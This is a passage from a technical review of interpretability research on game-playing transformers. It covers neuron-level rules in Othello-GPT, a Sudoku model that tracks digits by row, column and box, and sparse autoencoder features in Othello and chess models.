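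Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested the idea more strictly and got a negative result. Maar defined rules for flipping discs by the disc at the end of the line, the direction and the number of discs to flip, and matched neurons to rules by their average activation over 10,000 games. For a given move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set all others to their average values. If the matched neurons did the flipping, the model should still have flipped the right discs. In most layers, it did no better than when Maar set every neuron to its average value. It did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that Maar's test replaced few of them.

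Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out readable rules, and says the code may contain a bug. The test covered only one family of rules, and L1N421, which responds to occupied squares instead of colours, doesn't belong to it. The result is still a useful warning, because several neurons had looked exactly right when Maar inspected them one at a time.

### Decision trees for single neurons

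Singh and colleagues replaced inspection by hand with an automatic method. They described each position with 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each square was mine, yours or empty, which square the last move was on, and which discs it had flipped. For every neuron, they trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation from these facts. The trees had a depth of four, so each prediction depended on at most four yes-or-no questions. Each path through a tree is an AND of the answers along it, and the paths that lead to high activation together form an OR of ANDs, like the rule for legal moves.

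In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). They did better than a sparse linear regression, which predicts activation as a weighted sum of a few facts. We would expect this if the neurons compute conjunctions, because a weighted sum of single-square facts fits a three-square pattern poorly. However, the penalty that keeps the regression sparse also makes it less accurate, so an ordinary regression would have been a fairer comparison. The trees also did better than RIPPER, an older program that learns rules made of ANDs, at predicting when a neuron was on.

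To check that the trees describe what the neurons contribute, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed these neurons or set them to their average activation, performance fell sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6.

A second experiment tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square lines that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly picked one line as the target and used the trees to find all neurons that respond to it. They switched these neurons off in positions that contained the target line but not the other and, as a control, in positions that contained only the other line. If the neurons detect the target line, switching them off should lower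 the move's probability more in positions with the target line.

| Effect on the move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

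The effect is clearly specific to the pattern, but smaller than the abstract suggests. Singh and colleagues report in the abstract that the damage was about five to ten times as strong for the target pattern as for the control. This holds only for the two strictest measures, and only after they left out the 12 squares next to the centre, where the results were poor. On average, probability dropped about twice as much for the target as for the control.

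Switching off the neurons also rarely eliminated the move. Even for the better 48 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the positions. One likely reason is that a third line can make the same move legal, and the selection process Singh and colleagues describe does not exclude such positions. Another is that the model may have backup mechanisms. Nanda points out that Othello-GPT's training used dropout, which encourages such mechanisms by randomly disabling parts of the network. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing some of the mechanisms behind the prediction.

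### The other half of the neurons

Some of the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may detect longer lines. A line with three opposing discs involves five squares, and no path in a tree of depth four can check them all. Of the 960 capturing lines, 428 (45%) have five or more squares, so the trees cannot fully describe a neuron that detects one of them. Long lines are rarer in actual games, and the contents of their squares are correlated, so a tree can sometimes detect one without checking every square. Still, deeper trees would probably explain more neurons.

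Other neurons may depend on facts that were not among the 320. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond to how far the game has progressed. Four questions about squares and the last move can only roughly capture this. Singh and colleagues also suggest that some computations may be spread over groups of neurons, so that no neuron can be understood on its own.

Finally, a neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns because of superposition. A tree of depth four has only 16 endpoints, too few to cover many such patterns. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, Zhang (2026) attributes the limited fit of the trees to superposition and tries to separate the mixed patterns first.

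Zhang trained a six-layer model with 128-dimensional activations on 6-by-6 Othello, then broke its computations into features using transcoders and sparse autoencoders. A *transcoder* is a wide network that replaces an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce its output with few active features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each residual stream activation from a few features. Both had up to 8,192 features per layer, and the model still predicted legal moves almost as well with either inserted. Zhang then used about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to train decision trees, up to ten levels deep, to predict when each feature was active. These facts included the contents of each square, the most recent moves, the directions of flips and the number of legal moves.

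The table shows the percentage of features whose trees reached a given F1 score. The percentages for F1 scores above 0.90 are calculated from the counts in the thesis.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1 | 84.9 | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 67.5 | 20.7 | 63.8 |
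| 3 | 4.9 | 48.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 57.6 | 10.2 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 70.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |

Zhang concludes that early layers contain simple features and late layers contain complex ones that are hard to break down into rules. The early features are simple, and many only indicate that nobody has yet played on a certain square. But the steady decline depends on the strict cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.90, the transcoder's share falls until layer 3 and then recovers to 71%, though Zhang notes that many of the trees in the last layer are too deep for people to understand. Zhang also sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature was active and inactive. If the scores come from these balanced samples, they overstate how well the trees perform on rare features, because false positives would be far more frequent in ordinary games.

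The decline may also reflect the choice of facts. Zhang found that random forests of 100 trees rarely did better than single trees. For 13% of transcoder features and 20% of autoencoder features, neither method reached an F1 score of 0.9, which suggests that the facts needed to describe these features were missing. Zhang argues that layers 3 to 5 compute which moves are legal, but the listed facts do not include whether a particular line allows a capture. These facts would be easy to add, since a 6-by-6 board has only 316 such lines. Lin and colleagues used this kind of description on the larger board and found hundreds of ordinary neurons that matched it almost perfectly.

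In one position, Zhang also switched off a layer-1 transcoder feature whose tree combined past moves, square contents and flips, and the total probability of legal moves rose from 75% to 91%. Features that respond to combinations can evidently make the prediction worse, as L1N421 does when it fires wrongly.

### Patterns in neurons, squares in the residual stream

Neurons that compute conjunctions are no evidence against an additive record of the board. They may even depend on one, since the idealized neuron works by adding up separate readouts of three squares. Whether the result makes the residual stream less additive depends on what the neuron writes. If $w$ holds its input weights, $b$ is its threshold and $u$ is its output vector, the neuron adds

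$$u \cdot \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x - b)$$

to the stream. For L1N421, $u$ points towards "yours" for three single squares, so the neuron only updates the record of separate squares. For L5N1393, $u$ mainly raises the score of one move. This does add a term to the stream that depends on several squares at once, a real interaction in the sense defined earlier.

Such interactions need not preserve the individual patterns. If all neurons for lines that start at C0 wrote the same vector, the residual stream would encode that C0 is legal but not which line makes it legal. If this were true for every move, the 960 patterns in the neurons would be reduced to 60 features in the stream, one per move. If the neurons wrote different vectors, a linear probe might recover the separate lines. Counting pattern neurons or probing for single squares cannot distinguish these cases.

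The stream contains at least some information about rules beyond the current contents of the squares. Cao and colleagues took games of random legal moves, replaced the last move with an illegal one in half of their examples, and trained a linear probe on layer 5 to tell legal and illegal endings apart. The probe was right 89% of the time.

The squares fit Li and colleagues' definition of a world model better than the patterns do, because the definition excludes anything that follows trivially from the task or the output. Whether C0 is legal is what the model has to output. Which line makes it legal is less trivial, since the output doesn't reveal it, but the lines still leave out much of the board. The squares determine all the patterns, but the reverse isn't true, because a disc that takes part in no possible capture could change colour without affecting any pattern.

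*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, treats Othello-GPT's model of the game as its activation patterns together with the pathways through which they influence predictions. On this view, the record of squares and the neurons that use it are both parts of one model, so there is no need to choose between them. The distinction still matters when editing the board, because changing the squares early enough lets the neurons recompute the patterns, whereas switching off a pattern neuron leaves the squares unchanged.

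The standard Othello-GPT still represents single squares accurately in its later layers. Cao and colleagues' per-square probes were 99.40% accurate at layer 5, 99.48% at layer 6 and 99.43% at layer 7. Wong suggests that later layers could replace the squares with patterns, since a model that has computed all the legal moves no longer needs an accurate board. Per-square probes would then undercount what the model had computed. In Zhang's smaller model, accuracy fell from 98.0% at layer 4 to 96.8% at layer 5, the last one, and Zhang suspects that this layer is beginning to specialize in the output. Limited space may also contribute, since single-square effects take up 68 of that model's 128 dimensions, compared with 124 of 512 in Othello-GPT. Overwriting squares it no longer needs would therefore free a larger share of its space.

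Conversely, a late probe can make the board look more important than it is at that point. Maar kept the output of the last attention layer but replaced the rest of the direct input to Othello-GPT's last MLP with activations from the end of layer 0, long before the model has worked out the board. The share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to only 0.061%. The attention layer may have passed on some of the board, but the last MLP evidently didn't depend much on the full board state that probes can still read there.

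## A Sudoku model that encodes rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

Per-square probes read more than 99% of the Othello board correctly, so any features for patterns of several discs are in addition to a readable record of the squares. In a model that solves Sudoku, per-cell probes give the wrong digit for about one filled cell in five. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) argue in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* that this model tracks which digits are present in each row, column and box, and has no comparable record of which digit is in which cell.

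### Learning from worked solutions

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid in which some cells already contain digits, called clues. The solver fills the other cells so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The rows, columns and boxes form 27 groups, and every cell belongs to three of them. A digit is a *candidate* for an empty cell if it does not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box.

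Kniazev and Fijalkow wrote a program that solves puzzles and records each step as a token. Each of the 729 combinations of cell and digit has its own token, such as R3C5=9 for a 9 in row 3, column 5. A record contains the clues, a marker that ends them, and then the program's moves. The program first fills cells that have only one candidate left, known as naked singles. It then looks for digits that have only one possible cell left in a row, column or box. When it finds neither, it guesses a digit for a cell with the fewest candidates. Other markers show where a guess begins and where it has failed, after which the program restores the board to its state before the guess. The program chooses at random among equally good moves, so the model cannot learn a fixed order.

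The recipe largely follows *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025), whose transformer reached 99% accuracy on random puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer has eight layers, 576-dimensional activations and 3,456 neurons in each MLP layer. They trained it on 2.7 million puzzles to predict only the tokens after the clues, and it solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

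### Four questions for the probes

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280, using the activations at the marker that ends the clues. The last row of the table comes from an earlier blog post on the same model, *A sudoku-solving transformer represents the board by substructure, not by cell*. That row reports the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

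| Question | Probes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this filled cell? | 81 | about 80% correct (layers 4 to 7) |
| Is this digit a candidate for this empty cell? | 729 | 100% exact match (layers 4 to 6) |
| Is this digit present in this group? | 243 | 100% exact match (from layer 4) |
| Is this cell filled? | 81 | AUC of 1.0 (layers 3 to 6) |

An exact match requires several yes-or-no answers to be right at once, such as all nine for a cell. The probes for cell contents did worse even though they were scored on an easier measure.

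The probes could not reliably find a cell's digit, but the model does encode whether each cell is filled, which it needs because it can only place digits in empty cells. The blog post's conclusion that the model "completely abstracts away the notion of individual cells" therefore goes too far.

Finding a legal placement in Sudoku rarely requires knowing which digit is in a particular cell. A 5 can go in an empty cell if the cell's row, column and box contain no 5. If one of those groups does contain a 5, its position within the group doesn't matter. In Othello, by contrast, the legality of a move depends on which disc is next to the empty square and which is behind it. Sudoku is therefore an unusually favourable case for features that describe whole groups.

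### A sum that cannot be undone

As explained earlier, the OR for a digit in a row is a plain sum, because the digit appears there at most once. Let $z_{rcd} = 1$ if the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ contains digit $d$, and 0 otherwise. The presence of the digit in the row is then

$$p_{\text{row } r,\,d} = \sum_{c=1}^{9} z_{rcd}$$

and the same holds for columns and boxes. All 243 group features are plain sums of the 729 cell facts.

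Suppose the model adds a vector $u$ to its activation $h$ for every digit present in every group. Each filled cell then contributes three vectors:

$$h = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{filled cells}} \big(u_{\text{row},d} + u_{\text{column},d} + u_{\text{box},d}\big)$$

This group code is an additive encoding, since each cell's contribution depends only on that cell's digit. It contains no conjunctive features and nothing nonlinear. Per-cell probes fail because different cells' contributions overlap too much. In the earlier example, 5s in R1C1 and R2C4 add up to the same vector as 5s in R1C4 and R2C1.

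We can also describe this as a tensor product in which each cell's role vector is the sum of a row vector, a column vector and a box vector. Smolensky's exact unbinding requires linearly independent roles, but the 81 roles here span only 21 dimensions.

Only 21 of a digit's 27 sums are independent. The digit's total over the top three rows must equal its total over the top three boxes, because both cover the same cells. There are three such equations for rows and three for columns, so six of the sums are redundant. The nine digits together have 189 independent sums. Knowing which cells are filled adds another 60, for a total of 249. Dukes and Nimegeers (2023), in *The linear system for Sudoku and a fractional completion threshold*, prove a general formula for Sudokus of any size, which also gives 249 for the ordinary grid. Specifying every cell takes 729 dimensions, so the group code and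 knowledge of which cells are filled leave 480 undetermined.

The group code loses the most information when the grid is full, because every group then contains every digit and all 243 features equal 1. Every completed grid therefore has the same code, and Giannoulis and colleagues estimate that there are about 6.67 × 10²¹ such grids. For example, *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2012) explains that if two digits are missing from a puzzle's clues, swapping them throughout a solution gives another solution. The group code is the same for both. The blog post is therefore wrong to say that the model's group features represent the full grid state.

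### Why the cell probes stop at 80%

A cell's digit is always present in all three of its groups. Kniazev and Fijalkow point out that the reverse need not hold, since the cell may be empty. It can also fail when the cell is filled, because other cells can place a second digit in all three groups. This can explain mistakes by the probes for cell contents, whereas empty cells cannot, because those probes choose only among the nine digits. For example, suppose R1C1 contains a 5, and R1C2 and R5C1 contain 7s. Then 7 is also present in row 1, column 1 and the first box, so a probe that uses only these three groups cannot distinguish a 5 in R1C1 from a 7.

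A rough calculation shows how often this should happen. Most of the three million puzzles have between 23 and 26 clues, according to OpenML (2022), a data repository that hosts the collection. If 25 clues are at random places in a solved grid, a given wrong digit appears in all three groups of a filled cell about 6% of the time. With eight wrong digits, a probe that picked at random among the right digit and any tied with it would be correct about 80% of the time. The figure is 83% with 23 clues and 78% with 26.

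This is very close to the measured plateau. A model that kept the group features and discarded the digits of individual cells would produce about the same score. The same assumptions predict an AUC of 0.97 for probes that detect whether a filled cell contains a given digit, and the blog post reports 0.983. The small difference may come from other rows, columns and boxes, which can help break ties.

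The 80% is better evidence for a group code than the perfect scores for group features. Group features are sums of cells, so an encoding that kept every cell separately readable would also give perfect scores for them.

Limited space doesn't force the model to discard the digits in individual cells. The model has 576 dimensions for 729 cell facts, so it can't give each fact its own dimension, but only about 25 facts are true at the end of the clues, which suits superposition. If the model used directions that treated all facts alike, a linear readout of a true fact would average about 0.79, and interference from the other facts would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. That difference is enough to identify nearly every digit.

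A shortage of training data for the probes is harder to rule out. Each cell is filled in only about 1,600 of the 5,120 training puzzles, or fewer than 200 for each digit, and each probe has to fit nine sets of 576 weights. The probes for group features could use all 5,120 puzzles. The score for cell contents might rise above 80% with more puzzles, which would be easy to check because Kniazev and Fijalkow held out 150,000. They also didn't try nonlinear probes, but the results would be difficult to interpret because a flexible enough probe could itself compute many digits from the groups and the filled cells.

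### Angles between candidate directions

The probes for candidates offer a separate test, because their directions should reflect how the model stores the information. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if its three presence features are all 0. On a group code, the probe for this should point against the sum $u_{\text{row}} + u_{\text{column}} + u_{\text{box}}$. If the group vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, each sum has length $\sqrt{3}$. For two cells that share only a row, the cosine of the angle between their probe directions is then

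$$\frac{(u_R + u_C + u_B)\cdot(u_R + u_{C'} + u_{B'})}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{3}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

because only $u_R \cdot u_R$ is not zero. Two cells that share a row and a box have a cosine of 2/3, and two cells with no group in common have a cosine of 0. At layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 for one shared group and 0.65 for two.

A very different code predicts nearly the same two figures, so they do not decisively confirm that the model encodes rows, columns and boxes. Suppose the model has a separate, perpendicular direction for each of the 81 cells that could contain the digit. Every cell shares a group with 20 neighbours, and the candidate probe for a cell could weight its neighbours' directions equally. The cosine between two cells' probes is then the number of neighbours the cells have in common, divided by 20. Cells that share one group have 7 common neighbours, which gives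 0.35, and cells that share two have 13, which gives 0.65.

The codes predict different values for cells that share no group but lie in the same *band* (three boxes side by side) or the same *stack* (three boxes on top of each other). For example, R1C1 and R2C4 have six neighbours in common, three in each box, so the cell code predicts 0.30.

| What the two cells share | Group code | Cell code | Measured, layer 6 |
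|---|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Column and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Row only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Column only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Box only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Only a band | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Only a stack | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| None of these | 0 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The last three rows clearly favour the group code. Even if the probe double-counted neighbours that share two groups with its cell, the cell code would still predict 0.25 for bands and stacks. The measured cosines match the group code best around layer 6. At layer 3, cells that share a row and a box have a cosine of 0.89, and at layer 8 even unrelated cells have a cosine of 0.12.

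### Editing the group features

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards at the end of the clues, along with the next step, in which digit $d$ goes into some cell. They left most of the first activation $h_1$ unchanged but replaced its components along three probe directions, for $d$ in the cell's row, column and box, with those of the second activation $h_2$:

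$$h_1' = h_1 + \sum_{S} \big(\hat w_S \cdot h_2 - \hat w_S \cdot h_1\big)\,\hat w_S$$

If the model uses these directions, the edit should make it treat $d$ as already present in all three groups and stop placing it in the cell. The placement's score was 16.8 before the edit, and editing layer 4 lowered it by 24.8 on average. The model's top prediction changed in more than 99% of cases, and in 73% the new prediction was a valid placement on the original board.

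The edits have a large but surprisingly unspecific effect. Group probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail on all later layers, while those from layers 4 to 7 are nearly interchangeable. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the group code first appears at layer 4. Yet edits to the three earliest layers also lowered the score by 9 to 15 points and changed the top prediction in at least 95% of cases. At the earliest layer, 72% of the new predictions were valid, almost the same share as at layer 4. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no edits of the same size along random directions, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the group features rather than from disturbing the model in general.

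They also report only the effect on the target placement and on the top prediction. If the model represents row 1 as already containing a 5, it should become less likely to place a 5 anywhere in that row. A change confined to one cell would point to a feature for that cell. An example in the blog post comes closer to this test. When the edit suppressed 4 as a candidate in column 9, the model predicted a 4 in the same row but in column 8. Five steps earlier in the same puzzle, R2C6 could only hold an 8. Suppressing 8 in row 2 made the model predict other digits for that cell, which suggests that it selects the cell and the digit separately.

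### Attention heads that collect clues

An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the sequence, so it is well suited to building features that describe a whole row, column or box. If a head attends to the clues in row 7 and maps every 5 there to the same vector, its output signals a 5 in row 7 without a nonlinear step.

Several heads in the middle layers concentrate on particular regions, such as one box, a band or a stack. Kniazev and Fijalkow projected these heads' outputs onto the scores for each placement. One head attends to a stack and distinguishes its three columns. When a digit is present in one of the columns, the head lowers the digit's score in every cell of that column and slightly raises it in the other two columns. When the digit is absent, the head raises its score throughout the column.

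They then replaced the output of three heads with its average over many puzzles and measured the scores of placements that repeat a digit in a group. If a head enforces the rules in its region, replacing its output should raise the scores of these illegal placements there.

| Region of the head | Change in its own region | Change in a comparison region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
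| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The changes are much smaller than those from editing activations, but they are better evidence because they occur only where the group code predicts them. Only three heads were tested, so how much of the board such heads cover together is still unknown.

### Neurons for cells with one candidate

The last MLP layer contains neurons that respond when a particular cell has exactly one candidate. To find them, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared each neuron's average activation when a cell had one candidate with its highest average for any other number of candidates. The difference was greater than 3 for 91 neurons. Of the board's 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

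Each of these neurons raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount and leaves other cells almost unchanged, so it does not choose the digit. Before the last MLP, the correct digit already had the highest score of the nine in 98.8% of more than a million naked singles. The uniform boost preserves that digit's lead over the other eight and raises the cell's scores above those of other cells.

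Kniazev and Fijalkow confirmed this on 1,000 boards with two naked singles. They set the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill to their average activation. The probability of the correct placement there fell by 0.59, while the score for the other naked single rose slightly. This test has a better control than the edits to group features, because both cells are on the same board and in the same run.

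The group code explains how the model can rank the digits of such a cell. The one remaining candidate is absent from all three groups, and every other digit is present in at least one, so a weighted sum of group features gives the candidate the highest score. But no weighted sum can reveal that only one candidate is left. Suppose the row of an empty cell contains either the digits 1 to 4 or the digits 5 to 8, and its column also contains one of these two sets, at fixed places outside the cell's box. If the sets differ, only 9 remains. If they are the same, five candidates remain. With $R$ and $C$ for the contributions of the row's and the column's digits to the activation,

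$$(R_{1\text{–}4} + C_{5\text{–}8}) + (R_{5\text{–}8} + C_{1\text{–}4}) = (R_{1\text{–}4} + C_{1\text{–}4}) + (R_{5\text{–}8} + C_{5\text{–}8})$$

The two boards with a naked single have the same total as the two without one, so no threshold on a weighted sum can separate them. This holds for every additive encoding of the grid, whether by groups or by cells.

A neuron applies its nonlinear function to just one weighted sum. If these 91 neurons respond to naked singles as reliably as they seem to, the activation entering the last MLP must already contain features that depend on several cells at once. The model therefore probably has features for combinations of cells, in addition to the sums that the group probes read. Earlier layers could produce these features by computing, for example, whether a digit is missing from all three of a cell's groups, but Kniazev and Fijalkow do not trace this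 step.

### Other models and other tokens

All these results come from a single trained model. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model with the same number of layers and dimensions. That model was trained on solutions without guesses and used three tokens (row, column and digit) for each placement. Shah and colleagues prompted the model for the digit of every empty cell and took its highest-scoring answers as its candidates. On puzzles the model solved correctly, these overlapped with the solver's candidates by 93% to 99%, depending on how full the grid was. This suggests that tracking candidates is common to such models, but a model could do this with either a group code or a cell code.

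There is one hint that the data format may affect which groups a model learns. Shah and colleagues found that their model more often missed cells it could have filled using the box rule, and suggested this was because its tokens specify rows and columns but not boxes. Kniazev and Fijalkow's tokens don't specify any groups, and their probes decoded information about rows, columns and boxes.

The group features persist as the model solves a puzzle. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes to later tokens, exact matches fell towards zero, but the AUC stayed at about 1.0 in layers 4 to 7. The probes' directions still separated present digits from absent ones, and only their thresholds no longer suited the fuller grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report this test for cell contents, so the 80% for cells applies only to the end of the clues.

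Even there, the model may have access to digits that the probes cannot find. Each clue is a token that specifies both a cell and its digit, and later positions can retrieve it through attention, so the model doesn't need to copy every clue to the last position. The same point matters for text models, which can spread a description over many tokens. In Othello, by contrast, no single token gives the current colour of a disc, so the model has to compute it.

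To recover from a failed guess, the model needs some access to individual placements, because it has to undo every placement made since the guess. The group features don't show which digits to remove from which cells, but the earlier tokens do. In one example from the blog post, the model guessed a 5 in column 7 and failed. At the marker for the next guess, the probe classified 5 as already present in column 7, though the program had removed it from the board. Once the model had placed a 1 in the cell instead, the probe again showed 5 as absent from the column. The direction that usually tracks which digits are in the column seems to have briefly kept the model from repeating its failed guess.

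## What sparse autoencoders find in Othello and chess models

Kniazev and Fijalkow found group features in their Sudoku model because they trained probes for them. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels, so it might find combinations that nobody has thought to probe for. It learns a set of directions that it can combine to rebuild a model's activations, and researchers then work out what each direction represents.

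### How a sparse autoencoder works

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe the standard design. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x - c) + t\big), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat x$ is its reconstruction, $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is that feature's direction, a vector of length 1. Training adjusts the directions as well as $W$, $t$ and $c$. Researchers call the list of directions the *dictionary*. It has more entries than the activation has dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 entries for activations with 512 dimensions.

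With so many directions and no limit on how many can be active, an autoencoder could rebuild any activation without finding anything meaningful. Training therefore minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The assumption behind this, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) explains in a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, is that each activation combines a few vectors out of a large unknown set.

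The method seems neutral because nothing in it refers to squares. The dictionary can contain a feature for each possible content of each square if the model stores single squares, or features for lines of discs or whole formations if the model stores those.

### Nine square features out of 180

Othello was an obvious test because linear probes had already found directions for single squares. In 2024, Robert Huben trained a new Othello model with Othello-GPT's architecture, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on its layer 6. For each of the 192 combinations of square and content, Huben checked whether any single feature could detect it with an AUC above 0.9. Linear probes exceeded that threshold for 180 combinations, all except those involving the four centre squares.

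Nine of the autoencoder's features passed, and all nine distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. The best feature for disc ownership reached 0.86, on a corner square. These are the easiest facts about the board because flips never change whether a square is occupied, and a disc in a corner cannot be flipped. When Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds, the features that passed were again mostly for squares near the centre and in the corners.

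Readers of Huben's report suggested trying earlier layers and using separate weights for the encoder and decoder instead of tied ones. With these changes, the count rose to 33 of 180.

Huben's Othello model was also weak. It was trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, made illegal predictions 5% of the time, and encoded the board less clearly, so that even linear probes got 10% of squares wrong. But this is probably not the main reason for the low count, because researchers working with Nanda had reported very similar results after training autoencoders of several sizes on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT.

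One of three explanations offered in the discussion was that Othello boards often contain runs of same-coloured discs, which a single feature might represent more efficiently than a separate feature for each disc. Consistent with this, Huben had found a feature that was most active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and less active when E2 to E6 were all white.

Another was that later layers keep mainly what the model needs to choose a legal move. One participant had trained autoencoders on the original model and found features for single squares in the middle layers but rarely in the later ones. There, the features more often stood for a few neighbouring squares with particular contents. Per-square probes still work at those layers, but a direction can be too faint for an autoencoder and clear enough for a probe. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $\alpha$ to the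 activation, perpendicular to everything else. The autoencoder minimizes $(\alpha - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives

$$f = \alpha - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

if this is positive, and 0 otherwise. It therefore leaves out every feature shorter than $\lambda/2$. A probe can simply use larger weights.

The last explanation was that Huben had not trained the autoencoder for long enough. Huben used about 21 million positions, whereas Karvonen and colleagues later used 300 million. The type of sparsity penalty also mattered. *Research report: Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders with OthelloGPT* (Quaisley, 2024) used Huben's method and code but got significantly better results with other ways of encouraging sparsity, such as a rule that favours the most active features.

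Huben's test is also strict enough to miss a property that a dictionary splits across several features. If a feature is active on a share $r$ of the boards with some property, equally strongly each time, and never on other boards, its AUC is $(1 + r)/2$, so it must be active on more than 80% of the boards with that property to exceed 0.9. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "D4 is mine and E4 is mine" and another for "D4 is mine and E4 is not". If each covers half the boards on which D4 is mine, both have an AUC of 0.75 and neither counts, even though the two together would determine whether D4 is mine.

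### One feature for a whole edge?

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained a model like Huben's and ran autoencoders on all eight layers. They looked for features that predict which discs are *stable*, so that neither player can flip them for the rest of the game. One feature at layer 2 predicted stability for six squares along the right edge. Its AUC fell steadily from 0.95 at the corner to 0.85 at the farthest square.

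Much of the pattern that makes this look like a group feature could come from the labels. Du and colleagues count a disc on an edge as stable only if the disc next to it is stable, so stability always spreads from a corner. A feature for "this corner is occupied" would therefore predict stability along both edges that meet there, though less well farther from the corner. It would not explain why the corner's neighbour on the right edge scored higher (0.91) than its neighbour on the top edge (0.86), so the feature may depend on more than the corner. Du and colleagues suggest that their stability features may consist of simpler ones for corners and edges. The features also varied between random seeds.

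### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two models, the original Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model was trained on the written moves of 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. They listed 768 simple facts about the chess board, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and 128 about the Othello board, leaving out facts about empty squares. They scored each autoencoder in two ways.

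*Coverage* measures whether the dictionary has one good feature for each fact. For every fact $g$ in the list $G$, it takes the best F1 score of any feature and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i;\, g)$$

*Board reconstruction* also uses features that imply a fact but aren't active every time it is true. For each feature, Karvonen and colleagues recorded all the facts that held in at least 95% of the positions where the feature was active. On 1,000 new games, they rebuilt each board from the facts implied by all active features and calculated the F1 score of the result.

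Karvonen describes a chess autoencoder feature, number 172, that shows how board reconstruction differs from coverage. When the feature is active at all, a white knight is on f3 in 98% of positions and a black bishop is on g4 in 79%. When its activity exceeds half its maximum, the bishop figure also rises to 98%. Strong activity therefore predicts both pieces, and board reconstruction can use the feature for both. Many positions probably have a white knight on f3 while the feature is inactive, in which case it adds little to coverage. Karvonen chose the reconstruction rule partly because human experts remember chess positions as groups of pieces. One reader wondered whether the feature instead tracks a particular opening, which would also predict several pieces at once.

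The best scores at layer 6 were as follows.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recover most of the board, but less of it than probes do. Karvonen and colleagues left out chess pieces on their starting squares, because the move number alone reveals many of them. Including these pieces raised the score of a first-layer autoencoder from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer has very little information about the board. The exact chess scores are uncertain, because an appendix gives the best autoencoder only 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

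In both games, reconstruction is much higher than coverage. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many features represent configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

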